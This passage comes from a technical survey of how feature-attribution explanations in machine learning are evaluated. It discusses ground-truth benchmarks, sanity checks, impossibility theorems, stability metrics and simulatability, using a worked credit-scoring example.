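The formula that generated the labels can replace the Shapley values as the key only if the model learned that formula. Suppose the labels come from 4a + 3b, and c again equals b. A model trained on this data might learn 4a + 3b, 4a + 3c, or something in between, and its predictions would be equally accurate. If it learned 4a + 3c, the correct attribution is (4, 0, 3, 0), which would be scored as wrong against the label formula's key of (4, 3, 0, 0).

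Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the model's accuracy to support the assumption that it learned the intended reasoning. Low accuracy would reveal a model that failed to learn the task, but accuracy can't distinguish these models from one another.

This gap may be why two papers describe OpenXAI differently. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul et al., 2024) credits it with synthetic data for comparison against ground truth, while a table in *XAI-Units* (2025) marks it as having no ground truth available. *XAI-Units* closes the gap by pairing each synthetic dataset with a neural network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they know what the network computes. However, hand-built networks may be much tidier than trained ones.

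*EXACT* (2024) takes the opposite view, that the known answer should come from the data, on the grounds that nobody can understand a model with many features without knowing the distribution it was trained on. This is reasonable for a scientist who uses a model to learn about a disease, but much less so for an applicant or an auditor, who needs to know what this particular model did, including whether it relied on features that a better model would have ignored.

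*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one can stand in for another. For example, with the two income records, b and c, a faithful ranking puts b above c for the model 4a + 3b and c above b for the equally accurate 4a + 3c. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave b and c unranked.

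### Scenes with one relevant object

For images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering software records which pixels belong to which object, so the evaluator knows where the sphere is. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones, all on the same 10,000 images. The network answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly.

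Two metrics compare a heat map with the pixels of the relevant object:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the object / attribution in the whole image

rank accuracy = share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the object, where K is the object's size in pixels

Neither requires the heat map to fill the object, which is sensible, since a network may need only part of it. Arras and colleagues tested ten methods, counting only questions the network answered correctly. The table gives average scores for five of the methods. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each neuron according to each input's contribution. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a replacement image to the real one. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network and stretches it over the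 image.

| | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects only | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on the benchmark itself. Someone explaining a real model has no known answers to tune against. Integrated Gradients falls from 0.71 to 0.27 on mass accuracy when it uses a black replacement image, as its inventors did. Grad-CAM's low scores seem to come partly from its coarse maps, since its rank accuracy triples when the object is large.

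The benchmark assumes that the network uses the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which can only be read off the object itself, and the scores hardly changed (LRP went from 0.85 to 0.87). This is good evidence that the network uses the object, but it may use other parts of the image too. To find "the tiny cyan sphere", for example, it may have to compare that sphere with the others. Nearly all the attribution that Integrated Gradients placed outside the target fell on other objects, and some of it could faithfully reflect such comparisons. The benchmark is therefore convincing evidence against a map that mostly highlights empty background, but weaker evidence that a method scoring 0.85 is more faithful than one scoring 0.71.

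### Planting a false cue

An evaluator can be more certain of what a model relies on by planting a cue in its training data. For example, the evaluator can stamp a small mark on every training photograph of one class, so that the model can identify the class from the mark. The evaluator then moves the mark to photographs of other classes. If the model assigns those photographs to the first class, it relies on the mark, and an explanation that omits the mark is wrong. This test does not depend on the labels or on anyone's opinion of what should matter.

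*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a closely related design. Each image contains two objects, such as a geometric shape and a handwritten digit. One model learns to name the shape and another learns to name the digit, so the correct explanation for the same image depends on the model. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label. The result for Guided Backpropagation was surprising because it had become the standard example of a method that ignores the model.

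### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

That reputation came from the experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's weights from the top layer (the one nearest the output) down. After each step, they measured how similar the new heat map was to the original. In a second version, they randomised a single layer each time and left the others intact. The test needs no known answer, because an explanation of what a model learned should change when the learning is destroyed.

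In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. The maps stayed similar through many layers of randomisation when compared by absolute value, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and its replacement, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

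The test spread quickly, and researchers began using the similarity scores to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons not to. The first concerns the similarity measure. A popular choice, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C)

where σ(AB) is the covariance between the two maps, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of zero, which makes this factor tiny. A program that ignored the model and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so they get some of this benefit too.

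Their second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and the model can respond only to what those lower layers pass up. If they do not respond to a patch of lake, the model cannot either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are at least ten times larger. By Binder and colleagues' formula, random weights then give the weak inputs the larger share of a positive total at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. Randomising one layer of such a network left its outputs strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should hardly have changed.

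Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect. That seems right, and it fits Nauta and colleagues' description of sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. But the result is easy to overinterpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which is more than the test can support.

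Failures also need careful interpretation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results vary with the technique used to randomise the weights, and the two-object experiment shows that they vary with the task. The CLEVR-XAI results also suggest that the task matters. About 80% of the attribution that Guided Backpropagation placed on objects was on the right one (0.58 of 0.72), whereas an edge detector would spread its attribution over every object in the scene. Arras and colleagues note that their ranking of both Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM is the opposite of Adebayo and colleagues'. Most likely, Guided Backpropagation does depend on the model, but this is hard to detect in a photograph of a single object.

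*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. Smooth MPRT averages each explanation over many slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing, which reduces the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of the attributions' entropy, roughly how disordered their values are, which should rise after the whole model is randomised. This removes the need to choose a layer order and similarity measure. It also prevents random numbers from passing the test, because they are just as disordered before randomisation as after. But it can miss real changes. If randomisation turned (4, 3, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 3, 4), the explanation would be completely different but its entropy would be the same.

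Dembinsky and colleagues list full, layer-by-layer, top-down and bottom-up versions of the test, so reporting only that a method "passed" doesn't tell the reader which version it passed.

### What some attributions cannot reveal

Even when a method passes all these tests, people will want to use its attributions to predict how the model will behave, for instance to tell an applicant whether a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for an important group of methods, there is no general guarantee that such predictions are correct.

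The main theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the replacement values. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Leave-one-out is not complete (its attributions for the credit score add up to 4 rather than 7), so the theorem does not apply to it.

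The feature must also vary continuously around the input, and at least some replacement values must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any way the user might ask about near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

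Now let the user try to distinguish two behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the attribution alone. Whatever rule they use,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly recognising the second. Each is measured on the model in the class for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

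The proof constructs models that share an attribution but behave differently. To illustrate this with the credit example, let the score instead be 4a + h(b), where h is some function of income, and let the applicant have b = 1 and the replacement value be 0. Linearity and completeness together imply that the attribution of b is h(1) − h(0).

| h(b) | Attribution of b | h(1.1) | Effect of slightly more income |
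|---|---|---|---|
| 3b | 3 | 3.3 | Score rises |
| 4b up to b = 0.75, then constant at 3 | 3 | 3.0 | None |
| 6b up to b = 0.75, then 9 − 6b | 3 | 2.4 | Score falls |

An applicant who learns that income contributed 3 points cannot tell which of these rows they are in. The attribution still correctly measures how their score differs from that of someone with no income. The theorem therefore shows that SHAP's numbers do not support one very common interpretation, but it does not prove that SHAP is unfaithful.

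Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case result matters in practice by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the experiment treated single pixels as features, whereas people read heat maps by region. The tabular result is harder to dismiss, and one of the five tabular datasets was about credit approval.

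The theorem leaves some room. A plain gradient does reveal whether the model is sensitive to a feature, provided the change is small enough. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the end task precisely and then querying the model directly. An evaluator who wants to know whether the output depends on a feature can try n random values of it within a distance δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an effect of size ε with probability

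sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. For the applicant above, a single query at b = 1.1 shows what that raise would do. However, the evaluator has to know what to ask, and people often turn to explanations because they don't know what to ask.

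### From a planted case to a real one

Failure on a test with a planted cue is better evidence of how an explanation method will perform elsewhere than success is. If the method misses a cue that the model has been shown to use, we can't assume it would catch a similar one in another case. Success shows only that the method can work under the test's conditions, which are usually favourable. The evaluator knows where the planted mark is and will recognise it in a heat map, but someone inspecting a real model for unknown faults may see the same highlighted corner and not realise that it matters.

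Success on a test is stronger evidence when the test closely resembles the real case. In XAI-Bench, the correlation between LIME's attributions and the effects of removing single features fell by as much as 90% when the features were almost perfectly correlated. The metric may account for part of that fall, since removing a feature has little effect when the others largely determine its value. But Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) re-tested five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features, far fewer than many real models have.

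Liu and colleagues suggest generating artificial data with the same correlations as the real dataset, as they did with the wine data. They admit that a gap between the two almost certainly remains, but this is a better basis for trust than a generic benchmark. A lender with two nearly identical income records, for example, should at least plant its test cue in data that contains a similar pair.

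## How stable is an explanation when little has changed?

The lender's two income records will rarely match exactly. Suppose the employer's figure b is 1 and the bank's figure c is 0.99, and a month later the two figures have swapped. The score, 4a + 3·max(b, c), is 7 both times. But a gradient attribution, which gives each feature the rate at which the score rises as that feature grows, changes from (4, 3, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 3, 0). The bank's record goes from irrelevant to important for no reason the applicant can see.

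Explanations change for several different reasons, and a robustness score means little until the reader knows which of them the evaluator tested.

| What changes | What stays the same | Typical metric |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and method | Local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity, relative stability |
| The random draws inside the method | Model and input | Distance or rank overlap between runs |
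| The model, through retraining or a different design | Input and prediction | Rank correlation or overlap between models |
| The set of features, or the population | The information available, roughly | Redundancy and drift scores |

### Small changes to the input

Write φ(x) for the attribution at input x, and ‖·‖ for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). Two standard metrics are

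local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over nearby inputs x′

max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ over inputs x′ within a distance r of x

When the income records swap, the gradient attribution moves by √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 and the input moves by √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0141, a ratio of 300. The same swap changes the attributions from other methods by very different amounts. The table uses zero as the replacement value for Shapley values and leave-one-out.

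| | Before | After | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 3, 0) | 4.24 | 300 |
| Shapley | (4, 1.515, 1.485, 0) | (4, 1.485, 1.515, 0) | 0.042 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | (4, 0.03, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0.03, 0) | 0.042 | 3 |
| Constant | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient has by far the worst score, yet it is correct both times. Before the swap, a slight rise in b adds three points per unit and a slight rise in c adds nothing. After the swap, the reverse is true. The constant explanation, which gives the same four numbers for everyone, is perfectly stable but useless. The Shapley values are also correct, but they divide the credit relative to an applicant with no income, and that division hardly depends on which record is higher by a hundredth.

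So stability can conflict with faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that capping the Lipschitz ratio makes explanations insensitive to every small change, including changes that alter the prediction. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* that if a model's output jumps at some input, any explanation that tracks the output must jump there too. The credit score shows that the conflict can also arise when the output never jumps but its slope changes abruptly, a case their theorem doesn't cover. Neural networks built from functions like max(0, z) have such slope changes throughout.

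The distance of 4.24 also depends on the units of the score. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) therefore scales every map to length one before computing max-sensitivity. It estimates max-sensitivity from 50 perturbed copies within a radius of 0.1. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes relative stability, which compares proportional changes instead. Measured by length, the gradient attribution changes by 85% and the input by 0.7%, a ratio of about 120 whatever the units.

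Two other versions of relative stability divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or in its internal activations. The output version fails on the income swap because the output does not change, so the software divides by zero or by a small constant its programmer chose. The activation version penalizes an explanation less for changing when the model has switched its internal route, which seems right, but it requires access to the model's internals.

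### Average case and worst case

Both metrics above measure the worst case. An average-case metric averages the effects of random changes. For example, *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the input, rescales each attribution to sum to one, and subtracts the average divergence between the attributions from one. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports both the average and the maximum, because one large deviation can matter in a high-stakes decision even when the average is small.

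The average depends heavily on the size of the noise. Add independent Gaussian noise to the two income records, starting from b = 1 and c = 0.99:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Share of draws in which the gradient flips | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost none | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 24% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 2.00 |

An evaluator could report anything from perfect stability to serious instability for this one applicant, depending on how large a change to the records they test. The defensible size is the records' actual measurement error, which the lender can estimate and the evaluator should state.

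Maxima have the opposite weakness, since an evaluator can only estimate them from samples. If the explanation jumps in 1% of the neighbourhood, 50 random draws will miss the jump about 61% of the time. The reported maximum is therefore only a lower bound on the true one. Deliberate searches find bad cases much better than random draws do, so a good average score doesn't protect against someone who is looking for them. Sengupta and colleagues cite several studies in which small input changes substantially reordered the attributions.

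### Running the same method again

LIME and KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works with any model) estimate their attributions from randomly altered copies of the input, so a second run on the same applicant gives different numbers.

We can calculate the size of this noise for the original applicant, whose records all equal 1. Suppose we estimate the Shapley values by restoring features in n random orders instead of all 24. Feature b gets 3 when it comes before c and 0 otherwise, so its average has a standard error of 1.5/√n, or 0.15 with 100 orders. More orders shrink this error, but two runs will still put different income records in second place about half the time, because the true values are tied.

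How bad that looks depends on the metric. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use three:

- The straight distance between the two attributions is typically about 0.3 here, on a score of 7.
- The top-k Jaccard distance is one minus the number of features in both top-k lists, divided by the number in either. For {a, b} and {a, c} it is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- Rank-biased overlap compares the lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top. One minus the overlap is 0.09 when b and c trade places.

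Hwang and colleagues argue that the straight-line distance can hide changes that readers would notice, since people read an explanation as a ranked list. In their leading example, a neural network refuses a loan with high confidence. Two SHAP runs on the same model and applicant give entirely different top three factors: credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second.

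They tested five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, two of them about credit, with five runs per setting. They varied the training seed and the explanation seed separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement between explanations on the smaller datasets, and rerunning the explanation caused more on the larger ones. High confidence in the prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation. The split between the two sources of disagreement is approximate because one of KernelSHAP's internal seeds had no effect in their set-up, so they could not hold that part of the randomness fixed.

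SHAP fills in missing features from a background sample of other people's records. Replacing that sample with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much better, but the results could be far from those obtained with the full background data, because predictions were now being explained relative to a different background. In general, then, a better stability score doesn't show that a method is still producing the intended explanation.

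A larger sample gives more reliable results but takes longer to compute. Explaining 9,000 applicants once, with 100 background records and 1,024 feature combinations each, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Rank metrics penalise a swap between two tied features as harshly as a swap between features with very different attributions. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) avoids this problem by checking how far apart two features' attributions are across repeated runs. The scores for LIME and SHAP barely depended on the number of runs, although using only five overstated the separation on one dataset.

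Sampling noise is also a useful baseline for every other robustness test. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how sorting numerical features into bins affects LIME and KernelSHAP, and compares the effect with the variation from changing only the seed, using 5,000 perturbations for LIME and 1,500 samples for KernelSHAP. Without this baseline, an evaluator can easily blame the binning for differences that rerunning with a different seed would have produced.

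### Another model with the same answers

Many different models can perform a task about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" in 2001. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) defines a Rashomon set as the models that are trained on the same data and perform nearly equally well. The two equally accurate models from the previous section, 4a + 3b and 4a + 3c, belong to one such set, but their correct attributions are (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3, 0). An applicant whose lender retrains its model overnight may therefore receive a different reason even though the explanation method is working correctly.

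*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP feature rankings of models that gave the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation was below 0.5. Two tree-based models usually agreed well, while a tree-based model and a linear one often did not. This is partly because, in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so it cannot depend on any other feature. A tree-based model can learn that education matters more for people with experience, and its SHAP values will reflect that.

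In the 35.4% figure, "the same prediction" means the same yes or no, so a model that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure count as agreeing. Such models may compute quite different things, and faithful explanations of them ought to differ. The figure also depends on the threshold. The attributions (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3, 0) have a rank correlation of exactly 0.5, so this pair would just miss being counted, even though the two notices would name different income records. The figure is a good estimate of how much an explanation depends on the lender's choice of model, but it is weak evidence about whether SHAP is reliable for the model the lender chose.

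Requiring models to be more accurate does not seem to make their explanations more stable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares pairs of networks that differ only in the randomness of their training and assign the same class to the same input. Loosening the accuracy threshold admitted many more models but hardly changed how well their attributions agreed, particularly on images. Varying the initial weights produced fewer near-optimal models than varying other sources of randomness, but those models often had markedly different attributions.

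A model's measured stability also depends on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The scores measure the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

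| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 comes last with both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. The networks also improved during fine-tuning, so some of the change in their heat maps may faithfully reflect what they learned. Still, the main conclusion holds that stability depends on the explanation method as well as the model. The income swap supports this, since explanations of the same credit model are a hundred times more stable with Shapley values than with gradients. A claim that a model has stable explanations is therefore incomplete unless it names the explanation method.

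### The Explanation Reliability Index

Sengupta and colleagues try to bring all these kinds of change under one formula, the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ, the drift, is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. An ERI of 1 means the explanation stayed the same. The index has five variants, which are based on four axioms.

| Variant | What changes | Axiom |
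|---|---|---|
| ERI-S | Small random noise in the input | The explanation moves at most in proportion to the noise |
| ERI-R | Two redundant features become one | The explanations before and after merging converge as the features become identical |
| ERI-M | Training checkpoints or retraining | Reliability approaches 1 as the change in the model shrinks |
| ERI-D | The population of inputs | The average explanation moves at most in proportion to the shift |
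| ERI-T | Successive steps in a time series | Shares the axiom for ERI-D |

An evaluator can average the scores across variants, but Sengupta and colleagues advise also reporting the lowest score, because the average can hide a severe failure.

For the income swap, the gradient attribution moves by 4.24, so ERI for that one change is 1/5.24 = 0.19. Suppose the lender divides its scores by ten, so that the applicant has 0.7 points instead of 7. The attributions shrink by the same factor, the drift becomes 0.424, and ERI rises to 0.70, even though neither the model nor the explanation has improved.

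Sengupta and colleagues allow for this by letting the evaluator normalise the distance. Dividing the drift by the length of the original attribution gives 0.54, and using cosine distance, which compares only directions, gives 0.74. Neither value depends on the units, but they still differ for the same jump. In the paper's experiments, the explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order under different distances (rank correlation of at least 0.92). ERI can therefore compare methods within a study that fixes the distance, but an ERI of 0.7 has no meaning by itself.

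The redundancy variant has a more basic problem, which is that it penalizes an even split of credit between duplicate features, even though the split loses no information. Suppose the lender merges b and c into a single income field, which gets an attribution of 3. To calculate ERI-R, one deletes the duplicate's entry from the old attribution and compares the rest with the new one. The Shapley values (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) become (4, 1.5, 0), and the new explanation is (4, 3, 0), so the drift is 1.5 and ERI-R is 0.40. Adding the two income entries together instead of deleting one would give a drift of zero and a score of 1.

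The experiments used recordings of brain activity (EEG), smartphone motion data, electricity demand in five Norwegian zones, and the CIFAR-10 images. Sengupta and colleagues averaged over ten random seeds and drew 500 samples for each estimate. These are their main results for the first three datasets:

| Data | Method | Noise | Redundancy | Time | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.682 |
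| EEG | SHAP | 0.949 | 0.914 | 0.012 | 0.841 |
| EEG | DeepLIFT | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.026 | 0.968 |
| EEG | Permutation | 0.996 | 0.967 | 0.475 | 0.832 |
| Motion | Integrated Gradients | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.323 |
| Motion | SHAP | 0.755 | 0.765 | 0.011 | −0.289 |
| Motion | DeepLIFT | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.014 | 0.782 |
| Motion | Permutation | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.418 | 0.833 |
| Electricity | Integrated Gradients | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.931 |
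| Electricity | SHAP | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| Electricity | DeepLIFT | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| Electricity | Permutation | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.930 |

It is unclear whether these numbers measure drift or reliability. Sengupta and colleagues label them as drift, so larger is worse, but their appendices quote several of the same figures as reliability scores, including 0.997 for Integrated Gradients under noise. If that were drift, its ERI would be 0.50. The time column seems to mix the two. For Integrated Gradients on EEG, the entry is 0.024 and the paper gives a reliability of 0.977, which is 1/(1 + 0.024), so the entry is drift. For electricity, the paper gives a reliability of roughly 0.95 to 0.97, which matches the entry itself, so that entry seems to be a reliability score.

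The value of −0.289 cannot be an average distance or a result of the ERI formula, because neither can be negative. It may be a cosine similarity, which can be negative, since one appendix describes the checkpoint score that way. Other appendices use 1 − Δ instead of 1/(1 + Δ).

The noise, redundancy and checkpoint columns are most likely reliability scores for these four methods. If so, explanations mostly withstand noise but vary a good deal during training. The CIFAR-10 results, which the paper clearly labels as ERI, fit this only in part. Integrated Gradients scores 0.992 for noise, 0.812 for redundancy and 0.987 for checkpoints.

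Only MCIR, which the same researchers developed, has perfect scores throughout, and they state that its drift is zero by construction. MCIR credits a feature with the information it adds beyond the features it is correlated with. By that definition, two identical income records get zero each, as they do with leave-one-out, but once the lender merges them, the single field gets a positive value. The explanation therefore changes, and its ERI-R should be below 1.

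Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation also scores 1, and they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. Their own test casts doubt on whether it is necessary. They used each of four explanations to pick features for a simple predictive model. The constant explanation had an ERI-T of 1, but the features it picked predicted nothing. Gradient times input, a simple local method, had an ERI-T of 0.21, and its features explained 87% of the variance, the most of any explanation tested.

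### What smoothing can guarantee

Sampling can show that an explanation is unstable, but it can't prove that no nearby input would change it. Smoothing can provide such a proof. One averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the applicant's records, as SmoothGrad does with images. For the credit score with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each income record, the average can be calculated exactly:

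| σ | Attributions of b and c before the swap | Ratio for the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 0 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 2.28 and 0.72 | 156 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 and 1.42 | 17 |

For this model, the ratio is guaranteed not to exceed about 1.7/σ, whatever the applicant's records are. No number of random tests could establish that bound.

The smoothed attribution describes nearby records instead of the applicant's own. With σ = 0.1, the applicant's record gets an attribution of 1.42, although raising the input by 0.005 would not change the model's output. Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness depends on the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a result that smoothing lowers max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen infidelity, the squared error of the attribution's predictions. This is consistent with the example because an infidelity test that uses large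 random perturbations also averages over nearby records. A test that changes one record slightly would favour the unsmoothed gradient.

Many smoothed methods come with measurements of stability instead of proofs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports max-sensitivity, a local Lipschitz constant and relative input stability for six network architectures. On each metric, the interquartile range of its method's scores does not overlap with that of any competitor. This is strong evidence of stability, but an explanation that never changed would score best on all three metrics, so we need a faithfulness score to judge whether the added stability is useful.

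*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) certifies something different. Here an explanation is a set of features that should be enough for the prediction. The method smooths the classifier itself by randomly dropping features, keeping each with probability λ, and averaging the outputs. Revealing one more feature can then change the average by at most λ, because the feature has an effect only when the random draw keeps it. Each added feature can lower the leading class by λ and raise the runner-up by λ, so the prediction is safe for up to

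r = (probability of the leading class − probability of the runner-up) / (2λ)

added features, where the classifier sees only the features in the explanation. A similar formula, which starts from the full input, covers features that someone removes.

If the gap is 0.6 and λ is 1/8, r is 2.4, so the certificate covers the addition of any two features. It does not certify that a slightly different input would get the same explanation, or that the chosen features are the ones that determined the decision. A randomly picked set of features would also get a certificate if the smoothed classifier were confident given only that set.

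Larger guarantees require a smaller λ, since the gap can't exceed 1 and r can't exceed 1/(2λ). But a classifier that is given few features at a time tends to be less accurate and less confident, which narrows the gap. An image with hundreds of patches can lose most of them and remain recognisable, but the lender has only four fields, and with λ = 1/8 about 59% of random draws would leave them all blank. The lender would also have to make its decisions with the averaged classifier, because the guarantee does not apply to the original one.

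## Can people understand and use the explanation?

The metrics so far don't measure whether people understand the explanation. An applicant may receive a faithful and stable list of attributions and still not know how to interpret it. Evaluators can use a program to measure the explanation's form instantly, or they can record how well people use it, which takes far longer and often gives disappointing results.

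### Measuring the form of an explanation

The simplest measure of clarity counts the features with a non-zero attribution. Two others measure how concentrated the attributions are. If p(i) is the size of feature i's attribution, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total, then

entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

L1/L2 ratio = Σ |φ(i)| / √(Σ φ(i)²)

Lower values mean a more concentrated explanation. With four features, entropy lies between 0 and 2 bits, and the ratio lies between 1 and 2. For the credit score:

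| Explanation | Features | Entropy | L1/L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shapley (4, 1.5, 1.5, 0) | 3 | 1.41 | 1.55 |
| Shapley, income records merged (4, 3, 0) | 2 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| All credit to the irrelevant field (0, 0, 0, 7) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last explanation is completely wrong, yet it ties for the best score on all three measures. The scores also don't depend on direction, so changing one 1.5 to −1.5 would leave them all the same, even though the applicant would now think that one of their income records had counted against them. The feature count has another weakness. If a sampling method returns 0.01 instead of 0 for the irrelevant field, the count rises from 3 to 4, while the ratio hardly changes.

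Evaluators count the conditions in rule-based explanations, but a short rule can still be of little help. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) gives an example. Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which a prediction nearly always holds, explained a model's positive prediction for a film review with one word, "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the model's output for an edited review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The rule was no use here because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

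Readability formulas serve the same purpose for prose. The Flesch reading-ease score, for instance, depends only on the average words per sentence and syllables per word, so "Your income was too low" and "Your income was too high" both score about 100, which counts as very easy.

### Predicting what the model will do

A more direct test of understanding is simulatability, meaning how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In a forward test, people predict the output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed version of that input.

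Suppose two readers know that the applicant scored 7. One has the leave-one-out attributions and the other has the Shapley values. Each predicts the score with some features missing by subtracting those features' attributions from 7.

| Set to zero | True score | Leave-one-out reader | Shapley reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bank's income record | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Both income records | 4 | 7 | 4 |

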